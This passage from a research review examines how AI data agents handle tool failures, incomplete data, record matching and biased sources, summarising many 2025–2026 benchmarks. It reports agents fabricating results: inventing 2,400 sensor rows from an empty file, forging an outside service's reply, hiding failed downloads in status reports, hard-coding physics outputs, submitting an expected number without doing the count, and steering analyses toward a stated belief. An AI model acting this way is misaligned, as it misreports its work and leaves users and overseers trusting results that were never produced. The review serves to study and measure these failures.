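A second experiment supports the idea that models need permission to stop. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The catalogue service was faulty and might, for example, ignore one condition and return a plausible count that was too high. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of the faulty runs. When a separate check warned them that the count had failed, they still did so in 70.1%. Adding permission to answer "cannot be determined" cut this to 18.2%, with a range of 0% to 59% across models.

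Permission without the warning barely helped, and 73.3% of answers were still wrong. The model needs evidence of a fault as well as a way to report it. In the bank-balance example, the model can see that evidence in the reply, but a wrong count gives no sign that it is wrong.

Dip and colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. Without protection, the models gave wrong counts in 70.2% of faulty runs, so newer models are not much better at spotting a plausible wrong number. An agent that repeats such a number has not fabricated it, because the number came from the tool. The runs with warnings are more worrying, because those agents had reason to doubt the count and still presented it as the answer.

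### Longer tasks and newer models

Real data work involves more than one question and one tool call. Three benchmarks gave agents longer jobs that they could not finish honestly or found very hard to finish. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) used scientific tasks with missing data or tools. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) required agents to reproduce the computed results of physics papers. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) paired ordinary tasks with versions that gave the agent a reason to misreport.

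| Benchmark | Design | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 33 tasks in 11 categories, where the right response is to report a problem | Seven, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Misconduct in 36 of 231 runs (15.6%) |
| Qiu and colleagues | 30 physics papers, each attempted three times | Five, including GPT-5.3-Codex | Made-up output in "several tasks", with no rate given |
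| Xu and colleagues | 550 pairs of tool-use tasks, as well as coding and long tasks | Nine, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | False reports in 2% to 24% of ordinary tool-use tasks, and 27% to 81% of the altered versions |

In one task, Yang and colleagues asked the agent to recommend maintenance for industrial machines, but the sensor file held nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows. It then named four machines, gave their average vibration and temperature, and wrote a maintenance schedule. Another task required a call to an outside AI service, but the agent had no key for it. Qwen3.5 wrote a fake reply in the service's format, including a message ID, and delivered its analysis as if the call had worked. Misconduct occurred in seven of 21 runs of tasks that required a tool or method the agent could not use, and in seven of 21 runs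 of tasks with missing data.

Yang and colleagues then tested how much the instructions contributed to this behavior. They ran the three missing-data tasks three times with each model under two prompts. One prompt forbade the agent to ask questions or to give up because of missing data, and the other left these orders out. Agents generated synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with the orders and in 35 of 63 without them. But they hid this in 13 runs with the orders and only two without. The orders seem to have had more effect on whether agents hid synthetic data than on whether they generated it.

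The abstract of *SciIntegrity-Bench* states that all seven models generated synthetic data when data were missing, but the run-by-run tables in its appendix contradict this. GPT-5.2 generated none in any of its 18 runs. With the orders in place, no model generated data for the electricity-demand task, where the file held a week of real readings, but the six models other than GPT-5.2 did in every run of the other two tasks. Because repeated runs usually gave the same result, the 63 runs provide less evidence than 63 independent observations would. Yang and colleagues also labelled the runs themselves and did not measure how well their labels agreed.

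The physics tasks show how ordinary coding problems can lead to fabrication. Typically, an agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the output files with fixed values, simple approximations or fitted curves instead of finding the cause. In one case, the plotting code did not use the simulation at all and drew the figures from decay formulas with hard-coded constants. The files had the right format, but some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

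The task instructions had explicitly banned this. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually lose track of early instructions during a long job, which they call "instruction drift". They did not test this explanation, for example by repeating the ban later in the run. The agents also had many failures to cover up, since none fully reproduced a single paper. Stronger models would presumably get stuck less often, but that alone would not make them more honest when they did.

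Xu and colleagues offer the best evidence on current models. In one task, an agent keeping records for an aircraft maintenance project has to download proof that an inspection took place, but the web address returns "404", the code for a missing page. The agent must then write a status report for someone who cannot see its files or tool log. An honest agent records that the download failed and that nobody has confirmed the inspection. The altered version of the task ends with the sentence "Users can't review the files; just return the download location."

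In the unaltered tool-use tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol misreported least often (2.2%) and DeepSeek V4-Pro most often (23.8%). Claude Opus 5 misreported in 9.3% of them. The average rate across the nine models rose from about 10% in the unaltered tasks to 51% in the altered versions. An earlier study, *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), found that most agents hid failed downloads and that some created the missing file themselves.

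These results do not fully fit the finding that models report a failure honestly if the tool signals it. In the tasks Xu and colleagues built, every tool failure came with an explicit error message, yet all nine models misreported some of the time. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* tested four agents on real files and databases and found a similar pattern. The agents gave false answers in 15.3% of runs where the system denied them permission to read a file, and in 14.7% of runs with a timeout. The study counts any wrong figure an agent asserts as a false answer, so some of these cases may be ordinary mistakes.

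The difference probably lies in the task. The model that answered bank-balance questions only had to find one value. An agent writing a report has to carry the error message through several more steps and then include it in a document meant to confirm success. A clear error signal therefore seems to help a great deal, but it is not enough for longer jobs.

### Why agents fabricate

An agent might give a false figure because it misread a tool's reply, because it felt bound to finish the task, or because it meant to deceive someone. The output can look the same in each case. (A model can also state falsehoods because of how it learned from its training text, but that does not explain why behaviour changes with a tool's reply.)

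Much of the fabrication that follows an unsignalled failure probably occurs because agents mistake a bad reply for a good one. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, agents that received partial or malformed data repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, which suggests that they noticed nothing wrong. When a call visibly failed, agents fabricated in 7.0% of the runs in which they retried at least three times, compared with 20.7% of those in which they retried once or not at all. Preventing agents from reasoning in writing before they acted raised fabrication by 8.3 percentage points, perhaps because such reasoning helps them notice bad replies.

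But misreading can't be the whole explanation. The agents that Dip and colleagues warned about a faulty count registered the warning, since their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 when there was no fault, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Yet in one test they still gave the suspect count in 64.4% of warned runs. An agent that writes a fake reply from an outside service must also have worked out that it has no real one.

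Pressure to finish is a better explanation for these cases. It would explain why a status line or permission to abstain helps so much, and why agents ordered not to stop concealed more. Yang and colleagues go further, arguing that models have an internal preference for completing tasks, since removing the orders did not reduce the use of synthetic data. Their experiment does not fully isolate such a preference, because the task still asked for a substantive report. A better comparison would include agents who were told that a short note explaining why the analysis was impossible counts as finishing the task.

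The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that threats are not the main source of the pressure. The researchers tested four kinds of inducement: threatened penalties or deadlines, promised rewards, weak oversight and conflicting goals. Rewards led to the most false reports in eight of the nine models, and penalties or deadlines led to the fewest in seven.

Deception, which Xu and colleagues define as misrepresenting the situation in pursuit of a goal, is harder to establish. Their tasks show that the agent had received the facts its report contradicted, which rules out simple ignorance, but they don't show what the agent was trying to achieve. Both versions of the aircraft task stated that the recipient could not inspect the files, but the altered version repeated this and also asked for a download location. An agent exploiting the lack of oversight would give a false location, but so would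 one that was just following the altered version's last sentence. An experiment could separate these explanations by keeping the request the same and varying only whether the recipient can check the files.

When Xu and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 only a promised reward, it misreported in 58.7% of tasks and refused outright in 24.2%. When they combined all four inducements, it misreported in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. This is hard to reconcile with a general willingness to deceive. Blatant encouragement seems to have made the model more cautious, while a mild incentive in an ordinary task did not. The result comes from one model, with the inducements added in a fixed order.

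Intent to deceive has the weakest support of the three explanations. The word "dishonest" in the bank-balance experiment is not evidence of such intent, because it covers a model that repeats "#Zx!!" as a balance, which is unlikely to deceive anyone.

### Recognising an invented value

Most of these rates depend on another model to judge the answers, which is harder in some studies than in others. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested whether model judges could spot agents that wrongly claimed to have completed a task. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65 on the main set of tasks. The judges tended to trust confident closing remarks. Sethi and colleagues' judge had an easier task because it saw the tool's reply, and every reply was unusable. Xu and colleagues gave their judge the facts of each task, and it agreed with human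 annotators on 97% of a sample of 100.

Comparing each answer with the known truth avoids some of this uncertainty. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, two judges agreed on 67% of runs when they classified the agent's behaviour, for example as going round in circles or drifting from the goal. They agreed on 94% when they only had to check the answer against the truth and label it correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

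However, a true answer can also lack any basis in the data. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents under security restrictions like those that companies use. One task was to download a public dataset and count its tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. In one run the system blocked the download, and the log contained no record of a successful retrieval or count. The agent still submitted 79586, which was correct. The automatic grader checked only for that number, so it passed the answer. Agents submitted the expected number in this way in 13 runs.

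The model may have seen the benchmark's answer during training, but Davidovich and colleagues note that the log does not show where the number came from. The number was still fabricated, because the model never did the count. If it had done the same on a newer version of the dataset, it would have given a wrong number just as confidently. A grader could have caught the fabrication by checking the tool log for a download and a count, as well as checking the answer.

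## Experiments on incomplete and wrongly combined data

An agent can give a wrong answer even when every value comes from a real source. Some rows may be missing, or the agent may have joined the wrong records, mixed up units or answered a slightly different question. Comparing the answer with the tool log will not catch these errors.

A wrong join is easy to miss. In an invented example, 80 patients waited 20 days for an appointment and another 20 waited 70 days, so the average wait is 30 days. An agent joins the patient list to a table of referrals in which each of the 20 long-waiting patients has two entries. The join counts those patients twice and raises the average to about 37 days, even though the query runs normally and every individual wait is correct.

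### Filling tables from the web

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could collect many easy-to-find facts into one complete table. Its 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, came from real user queries. One task asks for the date, tour, country, city and venue of every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. People spent an average of 2.3 hours and consulted an average of 44 web pages per task.

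The benchmark scores each table by cell, by row and as a whole. The cell and row scores are F1 scores, given here as percentages. A row counts only if all its cells are right, and a table counts as complete only if it has no missing, extra or wrong entries. The best system in 2025, a team of agents using OpenAI's o3 model, scored 57.3% on cells but completed only 5.1% of tables. Ten people who each tried two tasks alone, with any tools they liked, completed 20% of their tables.

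More recent systems do better. In *Web2BigTable*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one agent divides up the task and others work on the parts in parallel, sharing their findings in a common document. Before the test, the system worked through practice tasks with known answers and saved written instructions based on its mistakes. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, has a *WideSearch* page that gives results for newer models from August 2026. In *Ko-WideSearch*, Jeong (2026) created 228 similar tasks based on Korean sources and tested 20 models on them.

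| Source | System | Cells | Full rows | Complete tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | Team of o3 agents | 57.3% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Wong and colleagues | One person | 82.4% | 69.2% | 20.0% |
| Huang and colleagues | Web2BigTable | 80.1% | 63.5% | 38.5% |
| OpenRouter | GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | not given | 21.0% |
| Jeong | GPT-5.5 | 74.3% | 53.7% | 19.3% |

These scores are only roughly comparable. Jeong's cell score covers only the rows that the agent found. OpenRouter used 100 questions for its best run and gave the model excerpts from search results instead of full pages, which probably lowered its scores. But the WideSearch questions are public, so newer models may have seen some answers in training. Web2BigTable may also have benefited from practice on tasks with known answers. Even so, these differences don't easily explain a rise from 5.1% to 38.5% in under a year.

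Agents still have a lot of room for improvement on harder tests. *A-MapReduce* (2026) describes DeepWideSearch, a set of 220 tasks that require extra reasoning and verification before the agent starts collecting data on a large scale. *WebSwarm* (2026) reports that one team of agents using GLM-4.5, an older model, completed 6.0% of the English WideSearch tables but only 1.3% of the English DeepWideSearch tables.

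### Why whole tables fail

Errors in cells add up like errors in the steps of a long task. An English WideSearch table contains 939 values on average, so if errors were spread at random, getting every cell right in 21% of tables of that size would require about 99.8% of all cells to be correct.

GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 of the 100 tables entirely right with a cell score of only 84% because its errors clustered in certain tables. It averaged about 80% on the other 79. Clustering also helps explain how Web2BigTable got more tables entirely right with a lower cell score. A cell score is therefore a poor guide to how many tables someone could use without checking them.

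In Jeong's results, both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were better at finding the right rows than at filling them in. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on finding rows but much lower on filling them in. Claude Opus 4.7 found all or nearly all of the right rows in 82% of tasks, but in 66% of tasks it then got at least one value wrong, and it completed only 16%. One task is to list the elected head of each of 17 provinces in two elections, along with details such as party, turnout and the winner's age. An election results page gives most of this, but finding the ages requires a separate biography for each winner. Tables with more columns were harder, but those with more rows were not harder overall.

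In 2025, Wong and colleagues found that agents left out correct entries more often than they included wrong ones. Some agents overlooked part of the question when they divided it into searches, and others gave up after one failed search. Jeong checked three newer models for this imbalance and found none. But omissions still happen, and they are hard to see. In an example from OpenRouter, a model was asked to list certain clinics near Fresno, California. After one round of searching, it returned a tidy table with three of the six clinics, one of which had the wrong Saturday hours.

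More searching seems to help, but most tables still contain errors. When OpenRouter raised GPT-5.6 Sol's search limit from 1 round to 25, the share of complete tables rose from 13% to 21% with one search provider and from 13% to 16% with another. Jeong concludes that more searching does not help, because the models that searched most were among the lowest scorers. This is weaker evidence than OpenRouter's test of a single model, since poor models may search more because they are not finding what they need.

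Repeated attempts have a similar limit. Wong and colleagues gave one model, Kimi K2, 128 attempts at each task. The best attempt at each task had an average cell score of nearly 80%, but the model produced a perfect table for fewer than 20% of tasks. A user would get worse results, because picking the best attempt requires knowing the answer.

### Combining databases and files

Answering questions about company data often requires several databases. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) bases its tasks on interviews with six companies that were building data agents. The databases may use different query languages and may format the identifier for the same book or customer differently. Some questions also require knowledge that the data do not contain. For example, an analyst measuring how much a share price fluctuates has to use prices adjusted for stock splits, because a split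 that halves the price of each share would otherwise look like a crash.

An agent may also query the wrong database. *DSABench* (2026) has 815 tasks in which the agent must work out which databases it needs. Each task offers between 11 and 166 databases, with an average of about 66, and 618 of the tasks require several of them jointly. The benchmark scores the choice of databases separately from the queries, which distinguishes a bad query from a good query to the wrong database. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) add long documents and multimedia files in *DataSpace*, a benchmark used in the 2026 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition. They report that agents still have considerable room to improve on it.

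*TerraBench* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) breaks down in detail how this kind of work fails. Its 403 tasks require agents to combine weather records, satellite images, maps and simulations using 77 tools. Many of the reference solutions take 50 to 60 steps. The benchmark grades the choice of tools separately from the final answer, and accepts a numerical answer if it falls within a tolerance set for that quantity.

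| Model | Right tools | Answers within tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.6% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.9% | 3.7% |

According to the abstract, over 84% of numerical answers fell outside the tolerance across all models. In the failure analysis, however, the similar figure is a share of failed tasks. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, 84.6% included a number outside the tolerance, compared with 99.3% for a small Qwen model. Across all tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still missed about 77% of the answer values, including some that were not numbers.

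Agents often failed because they passed a wrong value to a tool, such as the wrong place, period or variable. This error occurred in 70% to 97% of failed tasks, depending on the model. Only 27.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks involved a wrong choice of tool. If an agent selects the right rainfall dataset but requests the wrong month, the tool will return real data and no error message.

A low score can have causes other than bad arithmetic or data handling. An answer in an unreadable format scores zero, and 85.1% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failed tasks had a missing or badly formatted answer. The tool score also depends on a reference solution, so it may penalise an agent that takes another valid route. Still, the correlation between choosing the right tools and getting the right numbers was only 0.36, so good tool choice is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

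Correct values can also be combined wrongly in climate data. On a regular grid of latitude and longitude, a cell at 60 degrees north covers about half the area of a cell at the equator. A plain average counts both equally, so it gives the polar regions too much weight. In one session that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited, an agent found the dataset of cell areas but did not use it. They also describe a hydrology experiment in which an agent left out a similar weighting, yet its figures came within a few per cent of the reference.

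These benchmarks provide little information about how common unit errors are. TerraBench's tolerances would catch most of them, but its failure categories do not separate them from other numerical errors. Jeong's grading program removes units before it compares numbers, so it would apparently accept a planet's diameter of 12,742 miles when the right answer was 12,742 kilometres.

### Matching columns and records

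Steiner and Bizer's pipeline matched columns perfectly but had an F1 of 0.937 on record linkage. If missed matches and false matches were equally common, it would miss about 6 of every 100 true matches and add about 6 false ones.

A missed match might leave one hospital listed twice or omit its figures from a second source. A false match might combine two hospitals and give one the other's waiting times. F1 counts both errors equally, so it doesn't show which is more common. An overall score can also hide higher error rates for some groups of people.

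Linking errors add up as the number of sources grows. If an agent links a list of hospitals to two other sources, and each link independently finds 94% of the true matches, only about 88% of hospitals will have data from both. An analysis that drops incomplete records would then lose about 12% of the hospitals without an error message.

Zhang notes that research on data cleaning and matching with language models usually reports accuracy, but not which changes the model made or what evidence it used. Merging also often overwrites the original records, so a false match can be hard to find and undo. Having another model check the results may not help much. Zhang cites evidence that models accept too many wrong facts when they check what other models extracted.

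### Queries that answer the wrong question

Researchers often test data agents on text-to-SQL, the task of turning a question into an SQL query. The usual test runs the agent's query and a reference query on the same database and compares the results. But two queries with different meanings can return the same result by chance. Suppose the question is how many patients have had an appointment, and the agent's query counts appointments instead of patients. If no patient in the test database has had more than one appointment, the two numbers match and the agent passes. The same query would give the wrong number for a hospital where some patients have had several appointments.

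*SpotIt* (2026), one of the studies Zhang cites, looks for such differences using formal verification, which analyzes the queries themselves instead of relying on one set of test data. Zhang reports that scores from test databases overstate how many queries are correct.

Ambiguous questions can also lead to an intent gap. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), also cited by Zhang, found that agents return plausible results based on unchecked assumptions. The agents often identified a question they should ask the user but never asked it. So recognising ambiguity better would not be enough, because the agent also has to act on it.

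Some queries return accurate information about the wrong period. Zhang cites an experiment in which systems that look up stored information gave outdated values 15% to 40% of the time when they had to answer. An empty result can also mislead. If a database starts in 2020, a search for events in 2018 will find none, and an agent may report that none took place.

### Repeated runs

An average score does not show whether an agent gets the same tasks right each time. Wong and colleagues ran each system four times on every task. The o3 team completed 5.1% of tables in an average run, but 9.5% at least once across the four runs. On average, it completed each of those 9.5% in only about half of its runs.

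Jeong ran three models three times each on 30 tasks. The row scores had standard deviations of 1.6 to 4.0 percentage points, so Jeong treats differences of more than about five points as reliable. This helps rank models, but a stable average does not mean that the same rows were right each time, which matters to a user who sees the table from only one run.

Web search results can change between runs, but agents are also inconsistent on other tasks. In one domain of a simulated customer-service test that Zhang cites, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was below 25%. In another study, accuracy varied by up to 15% between identical runs, even with the model set to minimise randomness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which Zhang also cites, found that 18 months of model releases brought clear gains in accuracy but only modest gains in consistency. Running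 an agent twice can reveal values that change, but not a mistake that the agent makes every time.

### Errors in the benchmarks

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), which Zhang cites, reports that experts found annotation errors in 52.8% of the BIRD Mini-Dev test set and 62.8% of a subset of the Spider 2.0 test set. Zhang notes that the figures differ between versions of the paper. If a reference query is wrong, the benchmark can mark a correct answer as wrong and gives a point to an agent that makes the same mistake as the annotator.

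Annotation errors could distort scores a great deal. If an agent scores 70% on a test where 52.8% of the questions have errors, and any of the verdicts on those questions could be wrong, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 17% to 100%. The real distortion is probably much smaller, because not every annotation error changes the verdict. But when the researchers rescored agents with corrected annotations, the rankings changed. A lead of a few points on the uncorrected tests is therefore poor evidence that one agent is better than another.

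Scores for complete tables are especially sensitive to errors, because one wrong cell in the reference table is enough to fail a perfect answer. One grading error can do the same. Wong and colleagues' grading program agreed with human experts 98.0% of the time. If it wrongly rejected 2% of correct cells at random, a perfect table of 100 cells would pass only 13% of the time. The true effect must be much smaller, since Web2BigTable passed 38.5% of the time on tables that are mostly larger than that, but grading errors may still account for some of the failures.

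Jeong used AI agents to build the reference tables, which makes errors in them a greater concern. A second agent independently listed the rows, and a further check removed columns whose values differed between sources. A native Korean speaker then reviewed a sample. To test whether strict grading caused the low scores, Jeong also had a model accept different spellings and equivalent place names. This raised the row scores of nine models by only 0.8 to 4.9 points, so strict grading explains little of the gap between finding rows and filling them in correctly.

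## Studies of bias in sources, matching and analysis

Random errors make a table less precise but tend to cancel out in an average. Biased errors push a result in one direction, so collecting more rows does not remove them. A data agent can introduce bias when it chooses sources, matches records, fills gaps or analyses the data.

### Which sources AI search finds

Much of the evidence on source choice comes from audits of AI search products, which answer questions and cite web pages. These products do less than an agent that compiles a table, but such an agent often starts with the same kind of search.

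In *Web search in Latin America*, Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared three search engines with four language models that could search the web. They sent 49,207 requests about 1,901 events in nine Latin American countries, varying the query language and the user's location. For people searching in their own country and language, an average of 41.3% of the news outlets that search engines returned were domestic. The share was lower for all four models, from 3.6 percentage points lower for GPT-4o mini to 11.6 lower for Perplexity Sonar.

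Foreign outlets therefore already dominated the search engines' results, and the models increased that dominance. Models often get their results from search engines, so the engines' rankings can affect the results before the models make their own selection. The domestic share also tended to be higher in countries with more registered websites. Only Brazil and Argentina had an average domestic share above 50% across all the systems.

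The audit also measured how often a system reused the same outlets. A system has an "effective number" of 100 outlets if there is a 1 in 100 chance that outlets picked from two random answers match. For English queries about events in a single country, every model had a lower number than the search engines. Results for local-language queries were mixed, and Grok drew on more outlets than the search engines.

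The models were already old when the audit came out, so the exact gaps may have changed. There is no correct share of domestic news, and a foreign outlet can be the better source. But an agent that relies mostly on foreign reporting to study local conditions may miss what only local outlets cover.

In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) tested more recent products. In June and July 2026, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview questions about mental health. Ten websites received 43.6% of the citations in English. Government and commercial health sites each received 22.6%, but the commercial share rose to 33.7% for questions about medication, where sellers have the most to gain. Adding "List your Sources." to the question changed each kind of site's share by at most about two percentage points.

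The researchers also asked three of the questions in six other languages. Sites on national domains, such as .jp for Japan, received 38.0% of citations for Japanese and Spanish questions but only 3.3% for Nepali and Twi, a language of Ghana. Counting only national domains exaggerates this gap, because many citations led to pages in the user's language on foreign sites. Including those pages raised the share for Twi from 2.5% to 37.6%. However, ChatGPT cited nothing in 33% of its Twi answers.

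Part of the language gap may come from the models themselves, as well as from what is on the web. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) tested whether models cited the right document when given an English question and a set of documents. The models were less accurate when the right document was in a language other than English, even if all the other documents were in that language too. The study tested only citation, not a complete search product.

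### Machine-written sources

AI search products cite machine-written pages. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four products and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, about 16% appeared to be machine-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

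The true share of machine-written pages among those the products cite is probably higher than the share Pangram flagged, because Pangram missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing machine-written text. If it missed the same proportion everywhere and never flagged human writing, the true share would be about 23%. Neither figure shows that the products prefer machine-written pages, because they might cite such pages at the same rate as they appear in the relevant material on the web. Testing for a preference would require knowing that rate.

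Laboratory studies test whether retrieval methods favour human-written or machine-written text by comparing passages with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) reviews earlier work in which retrievers that match texts by meaning favoured the machine-written versions. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this preference to training data in which superficial features of the text help predict relevance. Retrievers that match keywords show no consistent preference, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025).

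A model then writes an answer from the retrieved text. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) found that the model's apparent preference for machine-written text disappeared after controlling for whether the text still contained the answer. The bias therefore seems more likely to arise in some retrievers than in the model that writes the answer. These studies do not show how much the bias affects products people use.

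### Correcting a skewed search

One way to reduce bias in sources is to choose them to match a target distribution. Suppose 40% of cities publish English-language dashboards and have an average wait of 30 days, while the other 60% have an average wait of 60 days. The true average is 48 days. If an agent collects data from 50 cities and 45 of them have dashboards, the average in its table will be about 33 days. Requiring 20 cities with dashboards and 30 without would bring the expected average back to 48 days.

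The agent could instead keep its 50 cities and give the five without dashboards 60% of the weight, but one unusual city among those five could then distort the result. Neither approach works if the cities without dashboards publish nothing. The agent should then report how many cities it searched without finding data, so that readers don't assume the table covers them. The audits measured skew but did not test quotas or weights.

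In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search over many rounds and write a cited report. An agent that first finds a document supporting a claim may search for similar ones and stop before it finds any opposing evidence. The researchers tested a correction for this bias.

Their method starts with a fixed pool of documents and predicts how strongly each supports or opposes the claim, on a scale from −1 to 1. It then corrects the average prediction using the documents the agent read. An error on a document that had a 10% chance of selection counts three times as much as an error on one that had a 30% chance, because the agent will have missed more documents like the first.

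In 216 searches by a publicly available agent, averaging only the documents read gave a mean error of 0.57. The correction reduced this to 0.23, but nearly all of the gain came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.24 on their own. Putting supporting documents first instead of opposing ones changed the uncorrected estimate by 0.58 and the corrected one by 0.07. On questions from medical reviews, the correction reduced the error only from 0.174 to 0.158, but it was clearly more accurate than the predictions alone, which had an error of 0.257.

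When the agent cannot reach part of the pool, the method gives a range. For example, if the reachable documents average 0.3 and 20% of the pool is out of reach, the average for the whole pool must lie between 0.04 and 0.44. The range is a useful way to report what a search did not cover. But the method needs a list of every candidate document and the probability that the agent would select each one, and neither is available for the open web. It also cannot correct for a one-sided pool.

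### When matching works better for some groups

Record linkage often relies on names, birth dates and addresses. It will tend to miss more matches in groups whose names have several spellings, or whose members often move or change their surname.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 events, such as emergency readmissions. Linkage finds 95% of the events in group A and 80% in group B. The true rate is 10% in both groups, but the linked data show 9.5% and 8.0%, so group B appears to have about 16% fewer readmissions. Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If group B had 119 events instead of 100, linkage would find about 95 of them and the two groups would look the same.

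The remedy is to measure errors separately for each group. Dividing each group's count by the share of events found gives the true count of 100 events in both groups, but this requires estimating those shares from records with known matches. If linkage finds 80 of 100 known events in group B, the true share could plausibly be between about 71% and 87%, so the corrected rate would be between about 9.2% and 11.3%.

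False matches need a further correction. If linkage also gave an event to 1% of the people who had none, the data would show 104 events in group A and 89 in group B. Dividing by the shares found would give about 109 and 111, which is wrong for both. The full formula is:

true rate = (observed rate − false-event rate) ÷ (share of events found − false-event rate)

This gives 10% for both groups. The arithmetic holds for any linkage method, including one that uses a language model. Steiner and Bizer's linkage experiment did not link records of people, so it cannot show how much a language model's errors differ between groups.

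### Filled gaps

Imputation, or filling in a missing value with an estimate, can introduce bias if values are missing for a reason. In *What's the next frontier for Data-centric AI?*, Seedat, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that developers should make agents "data-savvy", meaning able to acquire, process and update data well. In their hypothetical example, a healthcare agent replaces missing blood pressure readings with the population average, unaware that the sickest patients are more likely to have no reading.

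For example, suppose 80 patients have an average blood pressure of 130, while the 20 sickest have no reading but would have averaged 90. Filling the gaps with 130 gives an overall average of 130 instead of the true 122. It also makes the sickest patients look normal, so a model trained on the data could fail to learn that very low blood pressure is a danger sign. Seedat and colleagues cite a 1999 study of survival data to argue that such a model would underestimate the risk of death. They did not test how often agents make this mistake.

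A language model might also fill a gap in the data from memory. Kerche and colleagues cite research in which models gave more accurate national figures, such as unemployment rates, for countries with stronger economies. An agent that relied on memory would therefore probably make larger errors for poorer countries.

One way to check imputation is to hide some known values, have the agent fill them in, and compare its errors across groups. But in the blood pressure example, the agent would pass this check because all the known readings come from healthier patients. Multiple imputation fills each gap with several plausible values and repeats the analysis for each set, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the guesses. This method can also mislead if the missing values differ from the known ones in ways the data do not reveal.

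### One dataset, many conclusions

Analysts can reach different conclusions from the same data without making an obvious mistake. In one experiment, 29 human teams examined whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of this, and nine did not. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave that dataset and two others to AI agents. Each agent received a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but chose how to clean the data, which variables to adjust for and which statistical model to use.

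The agents' conclusions varied widely. In a task on television news and political views, some estimates were positive and others negative, even among runs that passed another model's audit. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) also found that results differed between runs with the same prompt and settings, although it tested only one task and did not let models revise their code.

Two other experiments examined whether an agent's instructions could steer its conclusions. Both used survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told agents that they held one of two opposing beliefs, and repeated the experiment for three other questions. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, compared a neutral prompt with one that stated an anti-immigration belief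 and one that asked the agent to select results that fitted the hypothesis.

| Experiment | Agents and runs | Effect of a stated belief | Effect of a request for supporting results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertran and colleagues | Four models, 4,946 runs | Modest | 34 to 66 points more support than with a sceptical prompt |
| Miao and colleagues | Claude Code, 160 runs in the main test | Results moved towards the belief on all four questions | Not tested |
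| Alizadeh and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex, 20 runs of each per prompt | No detectable change in estimates | Support rose from 10% to 90% for Claude Code, and from 15% to 25% for Codex |

In all three experiments, researchers told agents to analyse the data and did not tell them to invent results. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, each agent fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then chose one to report. On immigration, the gap between agents with opposing beliefs was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap remained even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

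The gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as the agents saw their results. Agents with pro-immigration beliefs more often measured new arrivals, which tended to give positive estimates, and less often measured the total number of immigrants, which tended to give negative ones. At the end, agents also tended to report a result that suited their belief. Reviewers would have struggled to notice this, since an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses and a majority of a three-person expert panel found none in 31 of 40.

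Alizadeh and colleagues found no such shift, and differences between the experiments' designs may partly explain why. They averaged all the models that an agent ran, which would hide any tendency to pick one favourable result. They also compared one belief with a neutral prompt, while the other experiment compared two opposing beliefs. But a stated belief hardly changed the agents' final verdicts either, so averaging probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The experiments also used different versions of Claude and gave the agents different amounts of guidance. Whether a stated belief alone steers an agent probably depends on these details.

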